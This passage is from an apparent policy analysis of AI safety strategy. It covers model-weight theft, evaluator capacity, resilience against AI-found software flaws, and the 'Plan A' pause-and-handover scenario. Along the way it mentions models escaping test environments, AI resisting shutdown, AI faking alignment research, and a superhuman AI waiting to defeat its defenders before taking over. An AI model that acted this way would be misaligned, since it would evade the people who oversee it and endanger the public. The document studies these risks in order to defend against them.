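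Companies also have to decide how much to reveal about what their models can do and how they built them. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that revealing capabilities usually makes a race safer, except when the race is fierce and a company can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners on safety. The exception fits a result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where two hostile teams became more dangerous after learning each other's skill. Publishing methods slows the race in Gan's model, but it would also help people who might misuse them.

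A company can publish incidents and test results while showing its methods only to an evaluator, in confidence, and keeping the weights of its most dangerous models secret. Outsiders would then learn much of what they need to judge the risk, without getting the means to cause it. Rival states would find this harder because they fear leaks from a shared evaluator. A leak could even help a secret project that the safety checks were supposed to prevent.

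The table lists the conflicts and when each is likely to matter.

| Progress on one aim | What it can set back | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing visible failures | Safety effort by companies and governments | They respond strongly to failures and would have done similar work themselves |
| Better safety methods | Caution about building more capable AI | Developers were holding back because of the danger, and no rule limits capability |
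| Cheaper computing power for all | Safety | The safety tax θ is greater than α/β |
| More reliable AI | Time to prepare for its release | Companies release at a fixed level of reliability |
| International restraint | Checks on power | Those who approve AI projects also control the most powerful AI |
| Restraint by some countries | The lead of careful developers | Less careful rivals continue and can catch up |
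| A pause in large training runs | Gradual progress | Chips and algorithms keep improving, and the limit ends all at once |
| Open access to models | Protection against misuse | Attackers can remove the safeguards before defenders are ready |
| Secrecy | Outside checking and defence | Independent evaluators and defenders have no access |

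## What do resilience and other cross-cutting measures add to the rest?

Some of these conflicts would be less severe if governments employed more AI experts, or if hospitals and power companies could better withstand an attack. These two kinds of measure work differently, though people often group them together as "cross-cutting". Enabling measures, such as trained staff, better forecasting and information security, make other subgoals more likely to succeed. Resilience measures, such as cyber defences, vaccines, support for people who lose their jobs, and plans for restarting a power grid, limit the harm when other subgoals fail.

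The six cross-cutting actions in CFG's *AI Preparedness* include enabling measures, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and resilience measures, such as AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure. They also include research to make models harder to misuse, which is ordinary prevention. Another action, expanding Europe's computing infrastructure, could speed up AI capability as easily as it could speed up safety research.

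Let p be the probability that prevention fails and D the damage if it does, so the expected damage is pD. An enabling measure lowers p by helping another subgoal, and achieves nothing if nobody pursues that subgoal. Resilience lowers D. If p is 10% and D is 100, halving either one reduces the expected damage by 5, but once p has been halved, halving D reduces it by only 2.5. Prevention and resilience are therefore substitutes here, while an enabling measure and the subgoal it serves are usually complements.

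### How a stolen model ends a lead

Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend that time on safety research. After two months, the rival steals the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The remaining four months of the lead are gone. The rival needs enough chips to run the model but doesn't have to repeat the training, and it can use the stolen model to help build a stronger one. It can also remove the safeguards. The careful developer now has to start racing again or let the rival move ahead.

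The table shows how many months of safety work the developer can expect to finish before a theft, if the chance of theft is the same each month.

| Monthly chance of theft | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 20% | 3.0 months | 3.7 months |

Doubling the lead adds nearly four months of safety work when security is good but less than one month when it is poor, so security and a lead are complements. A developer that expects a theft also has less reason to slow down, so poor security can weaken restraint before any theft occurs.

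Scher and colleagues estimate that the real American lead over China is also about six months. It is much less clear how easily an intruder could steal a leading American model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) is evidence of a serious effort, but also of how much there was to fix, and we can't tell from the total how many issues could have exposed a model's weights.

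AI tools can also give intruders a way in. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Some flaws in AI tools could have exposed private networks, though the firm did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The escapes of models from test environments in 2026 are also indirect evidence, because companies rely on some of the same controls to contain models and block intruders.

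Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, it would not keep its lead forever. A rival can train its own model on answers from the leader's public model, and employees who change jobs take ideas with them.

### Evaluators and the pace of regulation

The compulsory evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint have to wait until the government has enough evaluators. One METR assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that pace, a small team could complete about four a year, so it would assess each of five leading companies about every 15 months. If a law required quarterly assessments, the government would need about four more teams to carry them out. If AI progress then doubled in speed, it would need twice as many teams in total to assess each company after the same amount of progress.

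Automated tests need less labour, but they work best on tasks with clear answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan frequent tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents produced. A regulator that wanted this kind of early warning would need experts' time for every round of tests.

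It would also need other kinds of expertise. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that tests of AI models have limited power to predict risk, and proposes also assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is. The same model may be more dangerous in a country with poorly protected hospitals, and judging that requires knowledge of hospitals.

CFG says that all its recommendations require technical experts inside government. But if governments hire evaluators from safety teams at AI companies, fewer people are left to do safety research. Training more people avoids this problem but takes longer, so governments have to start well before they pass a law that depends on those people.

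### The case for making resilience central

In an essay announcing STABL, a non-profit research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". One of their reasons is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if a company aligns its models and guards their weights, attackers will still have other models to use, so their targets will need to withstand attacks.

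Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capability. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt but need serious reform. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who rely on slower AI progress as the main protection and people who treat preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself.

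This position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* shares the concern about neglect. It observes that people make concrete plans for building and aligning powerful AI but say little about preparing society for it.

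Resilience, broadly defined, includes cybersecurity and public health, on which governments and companies already spend heavily for reasons unrelated to AI. The neglected part is probably preparing for attacks and disruptions that AI makes faster, cheaper or more common.

Other people doubt that the comparison with earlier technologies holds. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls it terrifying to acknowledge how different AI may be, and stresses the urgency of alignment and governance. The difference matters most once AI exceeds human ability. Defenders normally prepare for attackers like those they have already faced. An AI that plans better than they do could study their defences and wait until it was confident of winning. An equally capable AI could defend people only if they could trust it, so at that level resilience depends on alignment and can't replace it.

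Someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues can reply that even a very capable system would need money, machines and people's cooperation to turn its abilities into power, and that institutions can withhold all three. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI could gain power before institutions reacted. Kapoor and colleagues do take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and want to measure progress towards it.

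### Where resilience can replace prevention

Resilience can replace prevention only if it can remove most of the damage and people can still respond after prevention fails. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, resilience that removes 80% of the damage reduces the expected damage as much as prevention that lowers the chance to 2%. If resilience can remove only 5% of the damage, it does no more than lowering the chance to 9.5% would.

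The last column of the table is a judgment based on those two conditions.

| Risk | What resilience can do | Can it replace prevention? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyberattacks | Limit damage with software fixes, backups and manual controls | Largely |
| Engineered disease | Detect outbreaks early, supply protective equipment, develop vaccines | Partly, because many people could die before the response takes effect |
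| Job losses | Provide income support and retraining | Largely, because the harm comes from AI that works as intended |
| Seizure of power | Strengthen courts, elections and civilian control of the army | Only while these institutions still function |
| Loss of control over AI weaker than its defenders | Block its access to networks, shut down data centres | Partly |
| Loss of control over AI beyond human ability | Delay a takeover, at best | No |

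Spending on cyber defence can therefore reduce the need for some safeguards against misuse, but it is a poor reason to spend less on alignment. The distinction between misuse and loss of control also matters for restraint. CFG argues that making models harder to misuse would reduce the pressure for restrictive rules on open models. That is an advantage if misuse is the only concern, but some of those rules might also slow the development of systems that people can't control.

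### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Ordinary cyberattacks are the most favourable case in the table, but even there, speeding up one step does not speed up the whole defence. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded software flaws that year by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

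Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed it and reported it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers have written a fix, and users have installed it. Anthropic publishes figures on several of these steps for Project Glasswing, which since April has given outside organisations access to its strongest models for finding flaws. The project had 37,966 findings by 2 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 5,276 that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Of those 5,276, the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193.

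The figure of 217 makes the result look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported, compared with about 4% on the ledger's figures. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products.

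VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the critical reading. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some fixes may be missing. It also credits Anthropic with finding only about 0.5% of the year's recorded flaws, so maintainers may be fixing the others at a very different rate.

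Human review is the main delay before flaws are reported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000 possible flaws in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. If reviewers can check 100 findings a week, a model that produces 2,000 a week instead of 1,000 only makes the queue grow faster.

Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which moved much of the queue to them. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainer rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe a vulnerability, and confirmed six as low severity. Cornelißen's own, much smaller scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The two projects may cover very different software, but the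 contrast suggests that trained reviewers are now scarcer than flaws to review. In that case, this form of resilience depends on an enabling measure.

Attackers can exploit a flaw before maintainers fix it. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. Even a fix can help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study fixes and attack people who have not installed them.

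But attackers have not kept up with the new flaws either, and still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) cites figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give software maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that AI can now help write fixes, and that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic will agree on separate schedules for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure. For other software, the shorter deadline could protect users sooner, or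 it could give attackers details of a flaw that an overworked maintainer has not fixed.

Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the backlog is large but finite, and the few months' head start that closed models give defenders would be especially valuable while they clear it.

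## What does a plan that joins all the subgoals look like, and where could it break?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published on 9 July 2026, includes restraint, verification, safety research and resilience in a single plan. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if companies kept racing, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

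According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%, an estimate Kokotajlo discussed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised an estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan.

The scenario assumes that the US government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. It therefore tests whether good US decisions would be enough, but provides little evidence about whether the US would make them.

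### From finding the chips to trusting the AI

The chain starts with verification equipment, which would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the scenario. The first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and later ones would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre.

In the scenario, this equipment is in place in 2030. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that is right, a two-year project to build the equipment would have to start by the end of 2026 to finish by then.

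Monitoring devices don't help with chips that nobody has found, so the two governments trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The search depends on the governments also taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which would otherwise soon make any count out of date. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them.

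Both countries then move the chips they have found into licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's chips. These inspections make the next step, research transparency, enforceable. Companies have to publish how they train their models, including their alignment methods, but conversations with customers stay private. Without inspections, a company could hide its best work and publish only the rest.

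Transparency is also the plan's main protection against concentrated power. It lets companies that are behind catch up, so several companies in several countries end up with similar AI. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check, so there is no global regulator.

In the early 2030s, AI development speeds up again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. They need the monitored data centres to enforce the ceiling and the published research to judge whether raising it is safe. They keep raising it because the next stage needs AI that can do excellent research.

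They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. The research stage relies on containing AI that people do not yet fully trust. The first task is to make these systems honest enough to do alignment research without faking it. A vast number of them then work on how to align stronger systems. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years.

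People also need an income during the pause. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The government pays every citizen a yearly dividend, funded by an economy that roughly doubles every year. The dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Without the dividend, voters who had lost their jobs could easily turn against the arrangement.

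The last step is a handover around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned. AI gets the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. This requires an alignment method that works for AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. A method that works for superintelligence is harder to find, and the contributor would give the aligned systems until 2100 to find it if they asked for that long.

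### Limits on the length of the pause

Alignment research sets the minimum length of the pause. Three other things limit how long it can last.

The plan could break if its international agreement decays, as earlier ones have. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by one contributor's count. In the discussion of Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the plan's team gave the agreement about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading before 2040.

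To see how this limits the time for research, suppose the agreement starts in 2030, the pause begins in 2035, and the risk of failure is the same every year.

| Alignment research needed during the pause | Year of handover | Chance that the agreement lasts until then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2037 | 62% |
| 5 years | 2040 | 50% |
| 10 years | 2045 | 35% |
| 20 years | 2055 | 18% |

The contributor's account gives the research about ten years in one place, but elsewhere it puts the handover around 2040, which leaves only about five years. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but that helps only if the agreement survives. The agreement might become more stable over time, because the scenario includes lie detectors that make cheating much harder to hide.

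The second limit comes from the 1.5% of chips that nobody found. The scenario's hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. According to the team, the project has about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the agreement. The contributor says the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The team gives the project about a 10% chance of secretly matching the best human experts before 2040.

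These estimates depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At the past rate of about threefold a year, a hidden project that could use all the improvements would make up a thirtyfold disadvantage in about three years. At half that pace it would take about six years, and it would take about thirteen if efficiency improved by 30% a year. Some improvements work only with huge amounts of computing power, which would slow the project further.

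The third limit is that training gets cheaper for everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $28 million in ten years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, the same run would cost less than $500, and no agreement based on watching large data centres could prevent it.

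### Publishing research while trying to slow it down

The plan therefore has to slow algorithmic progress, yet it also makes companies publish their algorithms. In the online discussion of the scenario, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted limits on who may learn about advanced AI, like those that governments place on nuclear weapons research.

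The AI Futures Project replied that the plan already discourages this kind of discovery. The plan is designed so that most progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. A company that has to share its algorithms with competitors also has less reason to spend money finding better ones. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' safety cases. But the team was open to stricter limits if there was enough political will and a way to reduce that problem.

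Under the reader's alternative, American and Chinese officials would watch each other's laboratories and keep the results secret. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any dangerous new algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other.

The argument about incentives is the weaker part of the reply. The reader noted that many of the advances behind today's AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, including the Google team that published the transformer, the design used in modern language models. One of the plan's authors has reportedly accepted that slowing algorithmic progress will depend mostly on regulators rather than transparency.

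Regulators may be unable to do this. A different critic doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and imagined an American agency with 200 staff trying to find out whether an Indian company's new training method was dangerous while other companies were already copying it. If regulation only halved the rate of progress, then by the calculation above a hidden project would catch up with the pre-agreement leaders around 2036, just after the pause had begun. That is a much more serious threat than the team's 10% suggests, though the calculation favors the project by assuming it could use every published improvement.

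### Who decides that someone has cheated?

Even perfect monitoring only produces evidence, which people have to interpret. An unexplained signal from a data centre could mean cheating, an accident or a broken device. In the critic's story, a test shows that models may have become more inclined to scheme. The president needs months to persuade other leaders to act, because they are also dealing with a war and an environmental dispute.

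Kokotajlo's description of the agreement partly answers this. It would be more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, than a treaty that leaders sign and then leave to others. The officials could clear up many misunderstandings quickly, but they would still have to decide what to do about evidence that stayed ambiguous, possibly under pressure from leaders who wanted a particular answer.

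A wrong decision could do great harm because of how the plan enforces the agreement. If the agreement collapsed after years of chip production, the sudden jump that can follow any pause might be driven by ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's chips. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a world war.

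Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this vulnerability may not produce stability. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Data centres that can't survive an attack give each side a reason to strike first, or to seize them during a false alarm. Friedman prefers smaller forms of cooperation, such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of certain activities, which are closer to what Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026.

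### Would governments want this?

The scenario's president adopts the plan after an election in which AI is the main issue. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that this assumes politicians will come to see AI much as the AI safety community does, including the idea that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The reader also thought a government so worried about AI companies would be tempted to take them over, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

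Zvi, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, answers such doubts by pointing to Covid, when governments quickly adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that had looked impossible shortly before. Covid shows that a crisis can make drastic policies possible, but it is weaker evidence that governments would choose this particular policy or carry it out well for ten years.

China's leaders also have to agree. One reader noted that the plan might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening the small group that would have to sign it. The reply was that these leaders are losing the race, and could lose power or even their lives if the United States got superintelligence first. Zvi reports that China may accept equality in AI but not an agreement that preserves an American lead, while Americans may insist on keeping that lead.

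Since publication, Kokotajlo has come to favour having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The first steps would then not need China's consent. An early rule might make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. This approach depends on Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so that slowing American progress would slow both. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month American lead is less encouraging.

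Many accelerationists don't think superintelligence is coming for decades. If so, the plan would impose large costs to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, and Zvi agrees that people who believe this should oppose it. Others fear that controls on chips would lead to authoritarian government. Astral Codex Ten replies that the direct effect would probably be higher chip prices, perhaps by a few percent. It adds that the scenario's economy still grows faster than most accelerationists expect, but this is persuasive only to someone who already thinks AI can produce such growth.

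### Shutting everything down instead

The scenario includes four alternatives to Plan A. In Plan D, companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead of a few months to work on safety, and in Plan B it also sabotages Chinese AI to extend that lead. Plan S is a shutdown of AI development for an unspecified period. The team said in the online discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

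Plan S needs fewer things to go right. Nobody has to decide when to raise a ceiling, or manage millions of AI systems as capable as the best experts. One critic of Plan A thinks people would lose control of that many such systems under any rules. But without AI systems to do research, a shutdown would probably have to last much longer, and at the failure rate used above, an agreement has only an 18% chance of lasting 25 years.

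Supporters of a shutdown have proposed dismantling the chip industry so that a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous. One reader estimated that if governments destroyed the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10–20 years. Leaders would have that long to revive the agreement. The scenario's version of Plan S lets chip factories keep expanding slowly. Another reader called this a mistake because a race that restarted later would have more computing power behind it.

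The team thought that dismantling the industry could be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about hidden projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips could gain a great deal in a world that had given up AI, though it would gain little if everyone else had advanced AI. The reader replied that countries willing to destroy their own factories would probably be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that a hidden project would struggle to replace worn-out chips.

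Someone who worked on the scenario for months suggested a compromise: research on algorithms continues, but governments tightly restrict the supply of chips. That person thought this could gain 15–30 years. Governments would not have to police ideas, the hardest part of Plan A, and would instead control chip factories, which are much easier to find. But AI researchers would have less computing power for alignment work.

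### Which links have a fallback?

Some parts of Plan A can fail without ruining the rest. The table combines the team's answers with a judgment about what each fallback would leave unsolved.

| Link that fails | Fallback | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses an agreement | The United States regulates alone, or follows Plan B or C | Perhaps only months of extra time |
| Inspectors miss more chips than expected | Spies and informants look for hidden projects, and the pause ends sooner | Less time for alignment research |
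| Algorithms improve too fast | Stricter limits on research or on the chip supply | Nobody can take back what researchers have published |
| Containment is too weak for AI at the level of the best experts | Pause at a lower level of capability | Less capable AI researchers, so a longer pause |
| Alignment takes longer than expected | Extend the pause | The agreement may not last |
| The agreement collapses | Destroy the new data centres | A race from roughly the old starting point |
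| People hand over power to AI that isn't aligned | None | People may be unable to reverse the decision |

Several fallbacks use up time under the agreement. A lower ceiling, a slower search for alignment methods and an early end to the pause might each be manageable alone, but together they could easily leave too little time.

The team's risk estimates are also hard to reconcile. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race like the present one. If half of all agreements collapsed into such a race, that alone would put the risk above 25%. The 15% makes sense if most failing agreements weaken rather than collapse, or if the years before a collapse make the next race much safer. The chance of making that race safer is a reason to do as much alignment research as possible early in the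 agreement, since published safety methods would survive a collapse even if the data centres did not.

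## Should the subgoals be pursued as one portfolio or as separate targets?

Plan A would have governments, companies and researchers follow a single sequence for ten years. Nobody organises AI safety work like that today. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes how foundations, governments and AI companies decide separately which alignment research to fund, without a common measure of how much a project also advances AI capability. Whether these funders should plan together depends partly on what they want from a portfolio.

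### Two meanings of "portfolio"

People use "portfolio" for two ways of spreading money. One is to spread bets, as an investor does by buying shares in twenty companies because nobody knows which ones will do well. In AI safety, this means funding several alignment techniques in the hope that one works. The other is to fund things that are not much use without each other, as a hospital does when it buys an operating table and hires a surgeon. Funding chip monitoring together with the inspectors who will use it is a connected portfolio of this second kind.

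The difference matters most when a project is doing badly. Someone pursuing several independent projects can drop it for a better one, but someone whose other projects depend on it may have to spend more on it.

Developers can also keep some alignment methods in reserve, as Dung and Mai suggest. If AI systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a kind of training that makes resistance less likely. But several of the techniques Dung and Mai examine require their own training process, so developers can't simply add them to today's standard one. Even separate bets therefore need some planning, or the reserve methods may be unusable when needed.

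### Dividing ten units of effort

Suppose two subgoals each have a 20% chance of success, and neither outcome affects the other. A funder has ten units of effort, and each unit spent on a subgoal raises its chance of success by 6 percentage points.

| Allocation | Chances of the two subgoals | Overall success if both must succeed | Overall success if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten units on one | 80% and 20% | 16% | 84% |
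| Five units on each | 50% and 50% | 25% | 75% |

A budget should go entirely to one subgoal if either is enough for success, and be split between them if success requires both. A funder who considers these two cases equally likely gets a 50% chance of success from either allocation. If the subgoals' chances of being achieved are a and b, the average of ab and a + b − ab is (a + b)/2, which depends only on their total. One allocation becomes better if the funder thinks one case is more likely, so the funder needs at least a rough view of how the subgoals are connected.

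Diminishing returns favour splitting. Suppose the first five units spent on a subgoal add 8 points each and the next five add only 4 each. Concentrating still gives 80% and 20%, but splitting now gives 60% and 60%. If both subgoals must succeed, splitting gives a 36% chance of success, compared with 16% for concentrating. If either is enough, both approaches give 84%. In this example, the funder can therefore choose to split without knowing whether both subgoals are needed.

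Some work instead has increasing returns, because half a verification system may reassure nobody. Suppose the first five units spent on a subgoal add 2 points each and the next five add 10 each. Splitting ten units evenly gives two subgoals a 30% chance each, while concentrating them gives 80% and 20%. Concentrating is better even if both subgoals must succeed, since the chance of that is 16% rather than 9%. A funder with too little money to finish two such projects should finish one and look for a partner to finish the other.

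How a funder should divide its money also depends on what other funders do. Suppose, in the original example, that two funders have five units each and both subgoals must succeed. If they agree to take one subgoal each, the chance of success is 25%. If each independently picks one at random, they pick the same one half the time, and the average chance falls to 20.5%. If each divides its money evenly between the subgoals, the chance is 25% even without coordination. So a funder can safely specialise if it knows what the others are doing, and the field as a whole can have a balanced portfolio even if no single funder does.

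### Why plan together?

The strongest reason to pursue the subgoals as one portfolio is that people can otherwise miss a bottleneck. Suppose two subgoals must both succeed, and their chances are 80% and 20%. Adding 6 percentage points to the stronger one raises the overall chance by 1.2 points, while adding 6 to the weaker one raises it by 4.8. People working on the stronger subgoal may not notice this, because their own work is going well by their standards.

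Advocates of a common plan think that getting safety methods adopted is a bottleneck of this kind for the AI safety field. Even if researchers learned to control superintelligent AI, somebody would still have to make every developer pay for the method and use it. These advocates argue that even a poor plan is useful if everyone can see it, because its weak points show where to send people and money.

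Joint planning can also prevent work from happening in the wrong order. Khan found duties in OpenAI's blueprint that would begin before anyone could carry them out. Similarly, a test for a dangerous ability that is developed too early may be out of date by the time a regulator has the power to act on it, and someone would then have to pay for a new one.

A full plan can help even people who don't adopt it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo described Plan A as a floor for other proposals. Someone who hears a politician call for a ban on data centres can ask where the politician thinks the ban will lead, and whether that is as good as Plan A.

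Funders could get some of these benefits by using a common measure, without agreeing on a plan. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes estimating, for each grant, how closely the research is tied to progress in AI capability. It predicts that this would typically improve on separate decisions. With a lax limit and poor measurement, though, the money would go to much the same projects as now. This is a real possibility because there is still no agreed way to make the estimate for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

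### Why keep the targets separate?

A joint plan needs somebody who can move people and money, and nobody has that power over the whole field. A foundation can't order a company to slow down, and a company can't make Congress pass a law. People also have skills that don't transfer easily. If a plan needs fewer interpretability researchers and more treaty negotiators, retraining the researchers could take years.

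If everyone follows one plan, they all share its mistakes. An unusual idea that doesn't fit the plan may lose its funding, even though it may have been the one that would have worked. Planners can set aside money for such ideas, but then they are partly back to funding separate approaches.

They would also have to know which subgoals are worth reaching. In 2023, Muehlhauser recalled writing two years earlier that it was difficult to find intermediate goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance and had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other experienced people. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether slower AI progress would lower the risk.

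Without clear goals, Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough AI governance grants worth making. Few people shared its concern for the long-term future, so most of its grants in the field supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, did not. With clearer goals, it could have paid more such people to pursue those goals. Research into which goals were good might have solved this problem, but it was hard to write a research question that people without that concern could answer.

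One reader replied that such research was neglected rather than hard, and that useful goals had been easy to find, such as preparing officials to make good decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, and that it usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already lean towards its conclusions. People didn't even agree on making governments better informed about AI, partly because some doubted that it would matter much.

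Muehlhauser's later list of goals for US policy is explicitly unordered, but some of the goals depend on others. Muehlhauser thought that without a system for tracking advanced chips, developers could evade much of the rest of the list by using undeclared chips. Without licences for building the most advanced models, the government would struggle to enforce rules protecting those models from theft. So even a list of separate targets needed some joint planning.

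Plans also go out of date. In *The Checklist*, Bowman wanted tests for each safety level to be ready one level ahead of the models. About six months after he published it, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a similar commitment because dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into separate levels (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

### Targets that suit several plans

One compromise is to choose separate targets but check each against several possible plans. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* does this with Plans A to D and finds that many popular policies could help under one plan and do harm under another. For example, data centres that even a state can't break into would protect models from theft, but they could make it easier for a company to hide how far its AI has advanced. Export controls might preserve an American lead in a race but encourage smuggling,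 which makes an agreement harder to verify.

Marsh is more confident about helping the US government understand advanced AI and preparing it to coordinate with rivals. Congress could set up a small joint committee on AI, and the executive branch could start a register of chips. The government could also fund equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh sees a small risk even in hiring more experts, because a more capable government could write worse rules or take too much control of the industry.

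In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan are unsure how much automated AI research will speed up progress, but think the stakes justify some preparation anyway. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by Convergence Analysis, recommends choosing an end state and planning back from it. But because neither AI expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions, the group also recommends evaluating strategies across several scenarios.

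A policy that is harmless under every plan may still be useful under only one. A chip register is most useful if an agreement follows, and even the AI Futures Project thinks that something like Plan A is unlikely to happen. The register is therefore a good investment only if it is cheap or makes an agreement more likely. Marsh expects it to make one more likely, because two governments that can already count chips have less to fear from a deal. But funders who choose only policies that nobody could regret may neglect a bottleneck that needs a large and risky investment.

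### What happened to the plan of 2024

Few joint plans for AI safety have lasted long enough for anyone to judge them. In April 2026 a series of LessWrong posts, *Have we already lost?* (2026), looked back at one that its writer remembered from mid-2024. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time. AI companies would promise to pause if tests showed that a model had become too dangerous for their existing safeguards. As a less attractive alternative, a careful company might get far enough ahead to slow down on its own.
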